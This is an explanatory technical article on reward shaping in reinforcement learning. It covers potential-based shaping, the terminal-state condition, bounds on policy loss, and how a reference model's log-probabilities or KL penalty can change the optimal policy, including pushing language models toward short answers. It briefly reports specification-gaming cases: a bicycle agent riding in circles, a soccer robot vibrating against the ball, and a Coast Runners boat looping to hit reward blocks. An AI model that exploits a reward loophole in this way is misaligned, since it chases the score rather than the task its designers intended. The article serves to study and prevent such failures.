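# How adding a reference model's log-probabilities or Q-values to the reward can change the optimal policy

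## Reward shaping, reference models and the optimal policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and a number called the reward scores each step. The aim of training is to find the behaviour that collects the most reward. In many tasks the reward comes rarely or late, so designers often add a second reward to give the agent more to learn from. This practice is called reward shaping. The extra reward may come from a hand-written rule, such as a bonus for moving toward a goal, or from another trained model that scores each action. In both cases the agent is trained to maximise the sum of the two rewards, and the behaviour that does so can differ from the behaviour that is best for the task.

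### States, returns and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), includes an example of a corridor with four cells in a row and a goal beyond the fourth. The agent, a bicycle, can move one cell left or right. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move from the fourth cell into the goal, which gives 100. The state is the cell the bicycle occupies, and transitions are deterministic. The goal is a terminal state, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a state that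 leads only to itself and gives no further reward. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the sequence of states, actions and rewards along the way is called a trajectory.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or it can give each action a probability π(a|s). The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards shrunk by the discount:

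$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, and it also favours reaching rewards sooner. In Murphy's illustration, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The corridor example has no discounting (γ = 1), so each return is just the sum of the rewards.

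Three further quantities recur in everything that follows. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from s onward under some policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so it measures how much better or worse one action is than the policy's ordinary behaviour in that state. An optimal policy is one with the highest achievable value in every state, and an asterisk marks the values that belong to it. For the corridor they are easy to work out backwards from the goal:

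| Cell | V* | Q* of moving right | Q* of moving left | Advantage of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 | (no such move) | |
| 2 | 98 | 98 | 96 | −2 |
| 3 | 99 | 99 | 97 | −2 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 98 | −2 |

A step to the left costs 2 overall, one for the step and one for the step back. That difference between the best and the second-best action is the action gap. The Bellman equation expresses the same backward calculation in general form:

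$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation averages over the states the action might lead to. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* in each state. If two actions tie for the highest Q*, the task has more than one optimal policy.

### What shaping is for

An agent does not start with this table and has to estimate the values from experience, which is nearly useless at first if the reward is sparse. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) uses a 20 by 20 grid in which the agent starts in one corner and earns +1 for reaching the opposite corner and 0 everywhere else. The shortest route takes 38 moves, and until the agent has reached the far corner at least once, its rewards give it no way to tell which actions are better. Larger problems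 can require enormous amounts of experience. The same paper cites OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play a video game and needed 180 years' worth of play for each day of training.

Reward shaping adds feedback where the task reward R gives none. The agent receives R + αψ(s,a), where ψ is the shaping term and the weight α sets its strength. When the extra reward also depends on the next state s′, it is usually written F(s,a,s′). In the grid, a small bonus for each move toward the far corner would give the agent feedback on its first step.

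Such a bonus can change how fast the agent learns, measured by the number of episodes before its behaviour is good. It can also change what the agent learns, because the policy with the highest total of R + αψ may no longer be the one with the highest total of R. If the shaping term affects only speed, a learner with unlimited experience and a flawless algorithm will reach the same policy with or without it. If that learner reaches a different policy, the term has changed the optimal policy, and more training will only bring the agent closer to the wrong target. Policy invariance means that the optimal policies are the same with and without the shaping term. Policy drift is the movement of the optimal or learned policy away from the one that is best for the task reward alone.

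A designer who distrusts the task reward may deliberately add a term to change the optimal policy. But a designer who adds a term only to help the agent learn needs a reason to expect that it will leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known failure. An agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal at the same time. In the first experiment, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and losing nothing on the other half. The learning algorithm had worked, because, as Randløv and Alstrøm noted, their reward function did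 reward this behaviour.

The same problem occurs in Klassen's corridor if each step to the right, except the final one, earns a bonus of 3. The reward for such a step is then −1 + 3 = 2, while the reward for a step to the left is still −1. One step right and one step left return the bicycle to where it started with a net reward of 1, and it can repeat them indefinitely. Without discounting, no policy that finishes is optimal, because repeating the two steps once more before finishing would earn a higher total reward.

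Discounting can hide the problem but does not remove it. With γ = 0.99, endless shuttling from the third cell is worth about 51 and heading straight for the goal is worth 101, so the bonus doesn't change the optimal policy. With γ = 0.999, the shuttling is worth about 501 and the goal about 102, so shuttling is worth more than reaching the goal. A shaping term that works in one setting may therefore fail in another. A different fix is to subtract 3 from the reward for each step to the left, so that a lap loses 2, as it did before the bonus was added.

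David Andre and Astro Teller had a similar problem with a soccer robot. They rewarded it for touching the ball, which is a sensible hint for a beginner. The robot learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible, because it could collect the reward repeatedly without getting any nearer to a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to the mathematical form of the added reward.

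The same problem has appeared in newer systems. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. Instead of finishing the race, it went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. They add that when the reward is slightly wrong, a better learning algorithm can produce worse behavior, because a weaker one may never find the loophole.

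According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of running in a humanoid robot, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simple, direct shaping rewards that don't guarantee policy invariance. This is evidence that such rewards are often useful in practice, but weaker evidence about whether they preserve the optimal policy, because a robot can run well under a policy that is not the best one for its original task.

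### Scores from a reference model

In the examples so far, people wrote the bonus by hand. The bonus can also come from a reference model, a fixed second model whose scores enter the reward. It might be a teacher trained earlier on the same task, a policy that imitates a human expert, the base model from which training began, or an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy) of the agent itself. Because the reference stays fixed while the agent learns, its scores remain in the reward even if the agent eventually outperforms it.

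One kind of score is the log-probability, log π_ref(a|s), the natural logarithm of the probability that the reference takes action a in state s. Suppose a reference moves right in the corridor nine times out of ten wherever it has a choice. Moving right then scores log 0.9, about −0.11, and moving left scores log 0.1, about −2.30. A log-probability is never positive, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. An action scores well if the reference is likely to take it, whether or not it leads to reward.

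The other kind is a Q-value, Q_ref(s,a), which estimates the return that follows an action, so it has the same units as the task reward. Even a perfectly accurate Q-value depends on which policy chooses the later actions. For the reference that moves right nine times in ten, the true Q-values in the third cell are about 98.75 for right and 96.28 for left. These are a little below the optimal 99 and 97 because this reference will waste some later steps, but they still rank the two actions correctly. With a worse reference, or one trained on a different task, the ranking can be wrong.

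Both scores are attractive because they are dense, meaning that every step gets a number, even before the agent has ever succeeded. They also take little compute, since a trained model can score an action in a single evaluation, without needing human feedback or the rest of the episode. Unlike a bonus for reaching a good state, they are specific to each action, so an agent can learn which action the reference model scores higher without trying each one.

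Much knowledge also comes naturally as advice about actions. In the grid of Behboudian and colleagues, the advice is +1 for any move right or down. They point out that a person or another agent may find it difficult or impossible to restate such advice in the forms of shaping that carry a guarantee. A reference model, for example, already produces a number for every action, and adding that number to the reward takes one line of code.

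### Entropy, the KL penalty and text as a sequence of decisions

Many modern algorithms also add terms to the reward that depend on the agent's own policy. One such term, the entropy bonus, rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. The entropy of a policy in a state is the average of −log π(a|s) over the actions it takes there. With two actions, it is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 for a nine-to-one split, and 0 if the policy always takes the same action. Designers use the bonus to keep an agent exploring, but it also changes the optimal policy. If the agent makes a single choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, the best policy without the bonus always takes the first. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy takes it about 73 per cent of the time, and with weight 0.1, more than 99.99 per cent. A statement about "the optimal policy" is therefore incomplete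 unless it specifies whether the objective includes an entropy bonus.

The KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, charges the agent for diverging from a reference model. For each action taken, the cost is

$$\log \pi(a|s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)$$

multiplied by some weight. Averaged over the agent's own choices, this cost is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise. An agent that splits its moves evenly, next to a reference that splits them nine to one, pays about 0.51 per decision. Subtracting the cost from the reward means adding log π_ref(a|s) and also adding −log π(a|s), whose average is the entropy. So a KL penalty contains the reference's log-probability as a shaping term, together with an entropy bonus of the same weight. A designer who adds only the log-probability has half of a KL penalty, and there is no reason to expect the half to behave like the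 whole. The full penalty is a common way to hold a language model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning.

Language models fit the same framework if we treat text generation as a series of decisions. In the token-level decision process, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The transition appends the chosen token to the text. An episode ends when the model produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The task reward often arrives only then, for instance as a 1 for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem, so a long answer can involve thousands of decisions but only one informative reward. A second language model, the reference model, can provide a signal at every step by assigning a log-probability to each token. These sum to the reference model's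 log-probability for the whole answer.

An agent that writes text can't circle back to an earlier state as the bicycle can, because the text only grows. But it can still choose how much to write, and if every token gets a score, a longer answer collects more scores.

In all these settings, whether an added reward changes the optimal policy depends on how it affects the comparison between whole trajectories. The bonus in the corridor caused a problem because a lap returned the bicycle to the same cell with a net gain in reward, and the extra penalty for steps to the left fixed it by cancelling the bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that an added reward preserves the optimal policy when it is a difference between potentials, which are numbers assigned to the states at the two ends of a step. A log-probability or Q-value attached to an action does not generally have that form, so this result does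 not guarantee that adding one preserves the optimal policy.

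## Which added rewards cancel and which do not

The corridor bonus, once it has a matching penalty for steps to the left, is a difference between potentials. Klassen gives the four cells the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step from the second cell to the third earns 6 − 3 = 3 and the step back earns 3 − 6 = −3. When the task has a discount factor, the new state's potential needs the same discount:

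$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that terms of this form, known as potential-based terms, leave the optimal policy unchanged whatever the transitions and the task reward. They also proved that every other shaping term changes the optimal policy in some task. Both results rely on the assumption that the task runs forever or ends in a state with potential zero. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Porteus had established a result similar to the first in 1975.

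### Why the terms cancel

Suppose the bicycle goes from the second cell to the goal in three steps, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of zero at the goal.

| Step | Shaping term | Discount | Discounted term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 1 | 2.40 |
| Cell 3 to cell 4 | 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.89 |
| Cell 4 to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | 0.81 | −7.29 |

The discounted terms add up to −3, which is minus the potential of the starting cell. They also add up to −3 if the bicycle first goes back to cell 1 and then rides to the goal, in which case the terms are −3, 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and −9 before discounting. The task return is 79.1 for the direct route and about 62.2 for the detour. Shaping lowers both by 3, to 76.1 and about 59.2, so the direct route is still better.

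The same thing happens on any trajectory. Each potential along the way enters the sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves, and the discounts match. The sum telescopes, leaving only the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γ^TΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect because it doesn't choose its starting state.

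Klassen's slides give the proof in terms of Q-values, which also covers random transitions. Start from the Bellman equation for the original task and subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and take it away again. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

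The first three terms in the brackets are the task reward plus the shaping term. So the quantity Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and with γ below 1 that equation has only one solution:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount of value, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The weight α doesn't affect this, because α times a potential is also a potential. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses the same proof, with the weight included, for a shaping reward used to train reasoning models.

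The identity holds for any fixed policy, not only the optimal one. A policy whose expected return is 5 below the optimum without shaping is therefore also 5 below it with shaping, and all advantages are unchanged. This matters because training usually stops at a good but suboptimal policy.

Shaping does change the learner's starting point, so a good potential acts as a good first guess of the Q-values. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates an entry after each step. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Wiewiora that Q-learning with a potential-based term performs the same updates as Q-learning without one, if the learner without the term starts with table entries that are higher by Φ(s).

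The best guess for Φ is the optimal value function, V*. In the undiscounted corridor, with Φ = V*, a step right from cell 2 earns −1 + 99 − 98 = 0 and a step left earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. These are the advantages of the two moves. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewards like these, none of which is above zero, as being in normal form. An agent could then act optimally by looking one step ahead. A designer who already knew V* would have little need to train the agent, so the practical use of the result is in looking for a potential that approximates V*.

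### The converse and its quantifiers

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full the other half of the theorem, which is easier to misread. If no potential produces the shaping term F, then for some transitions and some task reward, no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original task.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, build such a task from three states, following the proof by Ng and colleagues. From state 1 the agent can go directly to state 3, or it can go to state 2 and from there to state 3, where everything stops. The detour collects this much more shaping reward than the direct route:

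$$\Delta = F(1,2)+\gamma F(2,3)-F(1,3)$$

For a potential-based term with potential zero at state 3, Δ is zero. If Δ is not zero, the added term changes which route is better when the task reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the detour. When Δ is positive, for instance, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without the term, and the detour is better by Δ/2 with it. A bonus of 1 for entering state 2 makes Δ equal to 1. The task reward for the direct route is then 0.5, and the agent prefers the detour.

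If the task reward for the direct route is 5 instead of 0.5, the same bonus doesn't change the optimal policy, even though it still isn't derived from a potential. The converse is about terms that must leave the optimal policy unchanged in tasks not yet specified. It doesn't imply that a term that isn't potential-based changes the optimal policy in a given task. Ng and colleagues claimed only that such a term "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made".

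The original proof treats every transition between states as possible, but a designer usually knows that some are not. Someone training an agent in a grid, for example, may not know where the walls are but can rule out teleportation. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that this kind of partial knowledge often doesn't widen the choice of added rewards. Suppose the designer has a list of allowed transitions and, wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. Then potential-based terms are still the only ones that preserve the optimal policy for every task reward and every environment consistent with the list. To be sure that any other term preserves it, the designer has to know more about the transitions or the task reward.

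### Comparing totals instead of single steps

In the corridor, some rewards for states change the optimal policy, and some rewards for actions leave it unchanged. This contradicts the common summary of the theorem, which is that rewards for states are safe and rewards for actions are not.

A potential difference depends on the action because the action determines the next state. In the corridor, it adds 3 to the reward for moving right and subtracts 3 for moving left. We can define the same bonus by the action alone, as 3 for every move right and −3 for every move left, including the move into the goal. Without discounting, this bonus doesn't change the optimal policy, because every path from the first cell to the goal has exactly four more moves right than left and so receives a total bonus of 12.

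By contrast, a bonus that is the same for every action can change the optimal policy. With a bonus of 2 on every step in the corridor, each step short of the goal earns −1 + 2 = 1. The bicycle controls how many bonuses it collects, so it does best by never finishing. In a task that cannot end, the same bonus would leave the optimal policy unchanged for γ below 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the potential that produces a constant bonus c, which is c/(γ − 1) in every state.

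A shaping term cancels if, in each state, its expected discounted sum from that step onward does not depend on the action taken or the policy the agent follows afterwards. Jenner and colleagues call such a reward conservative, after the forces in physics whose work depends only on where a path begins and ends.

Another way to run the test is to imagine training an agent on the shaping term alone. If all policies earn the same return, adding the term to a task shifts every policy's return by the same constant and can't change their order. If some policies earn more than others, the term changes which policies are optimal in at least one task, such as one where the task reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal in that task before the shaping term is added, but afterward any policy that earns less than another from the term is no longer optimal.

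A general ψ(s,a) fails this test. To pass, it would need a potential that satisfies

$$\psi(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\right]-\Phi(s)$$

for every state and every action at once. A 20 by 20 grid with four moves has 1,600 pairs of state and action but only 400 states, so 400 adjustable potentials would have to reproduce 1,600 scores. Scores that come from somewhere else, such as another model, will match only by coincidence. The failure is plainest when two actions lead to the same next state. Their potential differences are then identical, while the log-probabilities of a reference model that favours one of them nine to one are 2.2 apart. Nothing that happens later can make up that difference, because the future is the same after both actions.

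Discounting also stops some added rewards from cancelling. With γ = 0.9, the bonus of 3 for right and −3 for left no longer cancels on a lap, because the bicycle gains 3 going right and loses only 2.7 on the way back. The γ in the formula therefore has to be the task's own. Researchers have also defined potentials on state-action pairs. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), which introduces the ADOPS method, points out that these preserve the optimum only if the trainer removes them from the final Q-values.

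### The state where an episode ends

Most training happens in episodes, where the term γ^TΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish. The agent's actions affect where it ends up, and therefore the size of this term. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals, each one step away from a state with potential zero. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent gets 1,000γ for entering the first goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 900 and 109.

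The shaping term in this example is a standard potential difference that depends only on states, yet it changes the optimal policy. Grześ fixes this with the terminal condition, which requires the potential to be zero in whatever state a trajectory ends, even if a time limit ended it. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in another trajectory that passes through it.

In an earlier doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step. That only moves the problem back by one state, since the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state. Zero potential works because the shaping reward on the last step cancels the potential the agent has built up, like the −9 in the bicycle's three-step ride. Without discounting, giving all goals the same potential is also safe, because every finished trajectory then gains the same constant. (Klassen's slides do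 this in the corridor, where the only goal has a potential of 9.) With γ below 1, a shared positive potential C adds γ^T C, which rewards finishing early.

The condition also applies to games with several players. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based terms preserve the Nash equilibria of such games, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone. They required the potential to be zero at terminal states. Grześ showed that the equilibria can change without this requirement, using a two-player game whose endings give rewards of 10, 9 and −10. A large enough potential on the −10 ending creates a new equilibrium in which both players steer toward it.

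The terminal condition also matters in text generation. Each state contains all the earlier tokens, so the sum of the token scores so far is a potential, but it isn't zero when the text ends.

Cipollone and colleagues describe a drawback of the condition that the potential be zero at the end of every episode. In tasks where only the goal gives a reward, all episodes that miss the goal then have the same shaped return, however close the agent came, so the shaping gives no lasting encouragement to explore near the goal. They therefore keep the terminal potentials, even though the shaped task then has a different optimum. They train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the task reward alone and supplies the final policy. They proved that the final policy still converges to the optimum of the original task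 if the learning algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another.

### Safe changes to a single task

For one particular task, many more changes to the reward are safe. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the complete class for fixed transitions, drawing on a proof from earlier work by Skalse and others. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old reward R₁ exactly when it is possible to give each state a number W(s) such that

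$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma W(s')\right]\le W(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. W is the optimal value function under the new reward. In effect, one may choose new values for the states freely, set the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and give every other action any reward that leaves it worse.

In the undiscounted corridor, an extra penalty of 50 for each move to the left belongs to this class. It isn't potential-based, since a lap now lowers the return by 52 instead of 2, but moving right is still best everywhere. A bonus for moving left also leaves the optimal policy unchanged as long as it stays below 2, the action gap. At exactly 2, a lap has no effect on the return, and above 2, each lap increases it.

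This freedom is hard to use in advance, because checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, which is what training was supposed to find out. The class also guarantees only that the optimal policies stay the same. Skalse and Abate proved that a much smaller set of changes preserves the ordering of all policies: adding potential-based terms, multiplying the reward by a positive constant, redistributing reward among an action's possible next states without changing its average, and combinations of these. For an agent that never reaches the optimum, that ordering may matter more than the optimal policy, because changing the order of mediocre policies can change which one the agent settles on.

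### How much a term can cost

When a shaping term doesn't cancel, the loss still has a ceiling. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted task reward of a policy and J_ψ(π) for its expected discounted sum of shaping terms. Let π* be the best policy for the task and π′ the best policy for r + αψ. On the shaped reward, π′ does at least as well as π*:

$$J_r(\pi')+\alpha J_\psi(\pi')\ge J_r(\pi^*)+\alpha J_\psi(\pi^*)$$

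Moving the task rewards to one side gives the loss:

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi')\le\alpha\left[J_\psi(\pi')-J_\psi(\pi^*)\right]\le\frac{\alpha(\max\psi-\min\psi)}{1-\gamma}$$

The last step holds because every shaping term lies between the minimum and the maximum, and the discounts 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). If episodes can end, every step after the end has a shaping term of zero, so we must include zero when taking the maximum and minimum. Otherwise the formula would give a loss of zero for the constant bonus that kept the bicycle from finishing.

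An agent can lose almost this much. Suppose it chooses between the same two actions forever, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. Action A has a task reward of 0.09 and a shaping score of 0, and action B has a task reward of 0 and a shaping score of 1. The upper bound on the loss is 0.1 × 1/0.01 = 10. The shaped reward is 0.09 for A and 0.1 for B, so the agent always takes B and loses a task return of 9.

The upper bound on the loss is much too high for some terms. A potential-based term that meets the terminal condition causes no loss, even if its values vary widely from step to step. We can therefore subtract any such term from ψ and measure the range of what remains, since only the part of ψ that no potential can remove counts towards the loss.

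The same inequality shows where the optimal action is secure. Suppose that π′ takes a suboptimal action in some state. Measured from that state, its loss of task return is at least the action gap, because even perfect play afterwards can't recover the difference. The loss also can't exceed the ceiling. So in any state where

$$\text{action gap} > \frac{\alpha(\max\psi-\min\psi)}{1-\gamma}$$

the policy that is best for the shaped reward still takes an action that is best for the task.

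This condition is sufficient but often far stricter than necessary. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, the smallest action gap is about 3.9. For the original bonus of 3, without the matching penalty, the condition guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same only if the weight is below 0.013. Direct calculation shows that the policy stays optimal until the weight reaches about 1.34, roughly a hundred times as much. The condition is so strict because it allows for the worst case, in which a wrong action leads to the maximum shaping term at every later step and the right action leads to the minimum, whereas doing laps in the corridor gains much less.

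A small action gap also doesn't guarantee a small total loss. In the example with actions A and B, taking B once and then returning to A reduces the return by only 0.09. The agent loses 9 because the shaping term is present at every step and the agent chooses B each time.

Log-probabilities have no minimum, so the ceiling is infinite for them, but the middle part of the inequality still limits the loss. J_ψ(π′) is at most zero, so the loss is at most α times the absolute value of the best policy's score. That absolute value is small if the reference model gives high probability to the best policy's actions, but it can be very large if the reference model almost never takes one of them.

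## What adding a reference model's log-probabilities does to the optimum

A single choice between two actions is enough to show how a reference model's log-probabilities can change the optimal policy. Action A pays 1.0 and action B pays 0.8, so the best policy for the task takes A. The reference model takes A one time in ten and B nine times in ten. With the reward r + α log π_ref, the two actions are worth

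$$A:\; 1.0+\alpha\log 0.1 = 1.0-2.303\,\alpha \qquad\quad B:\; 0.8+\alpha\log 0.9 = 0.8-0.105\,\alpha$$

A has the higher total reward while α log 9 is less than 0.2, which means α must be below about 0.091. Above that weight, the optimal policy always takes B, and more training won't change this because B is what the combined reward favors.

Only the ratio of the two reference probabilities matters here. If the reference had favoured A, a larger α would have widened A's lead. In a one-step choice, then, the term can make a worse action optimal only if the reference gives that action a higher probability than the best one and α is large enough to outweigh the difference in reward.

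*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko and colleagues, 2025) states as a corollary that adding α log π(a|s) from a teacher to the reward loses the guarantee of policy invariance and "may alter the optimal policy". It does not always do so, since at α = 0.05 the term does not change the optimum. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) lists the objectives that different uses of a teacher optimise. If the reward is the teacher's log-probability, the student maximises the log-probability that the teacher assigns to its actions. If the task reward is added, the student maximises the sum of the two. If the student instead uses the teacher's value function to help estimate returns, in the way the paper specifies, it still maximises only the task reward.

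### Actions the reference almost never takes

Suppose α is 0.05, so A still wins, and let the reference probability of A fall. A loses its lead once that probability drops below about 1.8 per cent. At α = 0.01 the threshold is about two in a billion. In general, A loses when

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} < e^{-(r_A-r_B)/\alpha}$$

so a smaller weight buys a great deal of tolerance. But no positive weight is safe for every reference, because the logarithm has no lower bound. An action with reference probability zero scores minus infinity, and the agent can never take it, whatever it pays.

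At any given point, a language model assigns very low probability to most of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. This is usually appropriate, but it becomes a problem when the best continuation is one that the reference model has rarely or never produced, which is also when reinforcement learning has the most to add.

One remedy is to set a minimum log-probability. If the designer replaces every log-probability below −5 with −5, then at α = 0.01 the term lowers the reward by at most 0.05 per step. This makes the maximum loss finite, whereas with raw log-probabilities it is infinite, but the term no longer distinguishes an unusual action from an absurd one when both are below the minimum.

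### Short episodes

Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them can only lower the reward at each step. An agent that can influence when the episode ends therefore loses less reward by ending it early. This is the opposite of the effect of the constant bonus, which kept the bicycle from finishing.

A reference that chooses uniformly among four actions shows this effect in isolation. It favors no action, but it adds α log 0.25, or about −1.39α, to the reward at every step. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.1 for each step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. With α = 0.1, the net reward per step is about −0.04, so the optimal policy is to fall immediately.

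In text generation, the same effect favours short answers. If the reference model's log-probability averages −0.5 per token and α = 0.01, the reference term adds −0.50 to the reward of a 100-token answer and −0.05 to that of a 10-token answer. With task rewards of 1.0 for the long answer and 0.6 for the short one, the totals are 0.50 and 0.55, so the short answer scores higher despite its lower task reward. This happens once α exceeds about 0.009, a weight that looks negligible next to a reward of 1.

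The marker that ends the text is also a token with a score, so where the agent stops affects its total. If the reference gives that marker a probability of one in a million in the middle of a sentence, stopping there lowers the total as much as 28 ordinary tokens would. The added log-probabilities therefore favour short texts that end where the reference model would plausibly end them. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme case: if the end marker is always at least as probable as every other token, a policy that maximises the summed log-probabilities ends the text immediately.

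In one experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained language models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained each one further with its own fine-tuned log-probabilities as the reward. To remove the length bias, they subtracted the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. The difference can be positive or negative, so a longer answer doesn't automatically score lower. The resulting models beat the fine-tuned ones in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons on three benchmarks. Without the subtraction, they won 40 to 51 per cent, so most were worse than the models they started from. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to length bias. Their proof makes that plausible, but win rates can't separate the effect of length from other effects of using the raw log-probabilities.

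### Adding an entropy bonus of the same weight

Completing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of the same weight α gives a different optimum. For a single choice, the agent now maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[r(a)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)-\alpha\log\pi(a)\right]$$

Write Z for the sum of π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/α) over the actions, and π̃(a) for π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/α)/Z, which is a probability distribution. The objective then rearranges to

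$$\alpha\log Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)$$

The first part doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if π equals π̃. So π̃ is the optimum. With more than one step the same argument applies in each state, with a Q-value in place of the immediate reward:

$$\pi^*(a|s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

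Here Q(s,a) is the task reward for the current step plus γ times the expected V of the next state, so it includes all later penalties but not the current step's. The agent multiplies the reference's probability for each action by a factor that grows with Q(s,a).

For actions A and B at α = 0.1, the weights are 0.1e¹⁰ and 0.9e⁸, so the optimal policy with the entropy bonus takes A with a probability of about 45 per cent. Without the bonus, the optimal policy at the same α never takes A.

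| α | Optimum without entropy | Its task reward | Share of A with the full KL penalty | Its average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | 1.00 | 86% | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | B | 0.80 | 45% | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | B | 0.80 | 23% | 0.85 |
| 1 | B | 0.80 | 12% | 0.82 |

At a low weight, the version without entropy does better because it always takes the best action. Once it switches actions, it earns 0.80, less than the 0.82 that the reference model earns on average by taking A one time in ten. Under the full KL penalty, the optimal policy must earn at least as much task reward as the reference, because copying the reference incurs no penalty. The log-probability alone gives no such guarantee, because it penalizes even an exact copy of the reference for every uncertain choice.

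The full KL penalty also treats length differently from the log-probability alone. Suppose the reference model writes the long good answers half the time and the short mediocre ones half the time. A long answer can be worded in so many ways that each wording has a tiny probability. The log-probability alone scores each wording separately, so the short answer wins. The KL-regularised optimum weights each kind of answer by its total probability under the reference, which is equal for the two, times exp(r/α). At α = 0.01, the long answers win by a factor of e⁴⁰. Under a KL penalty, length matters only to the extent that a longer answer moves the agent further from the reference.

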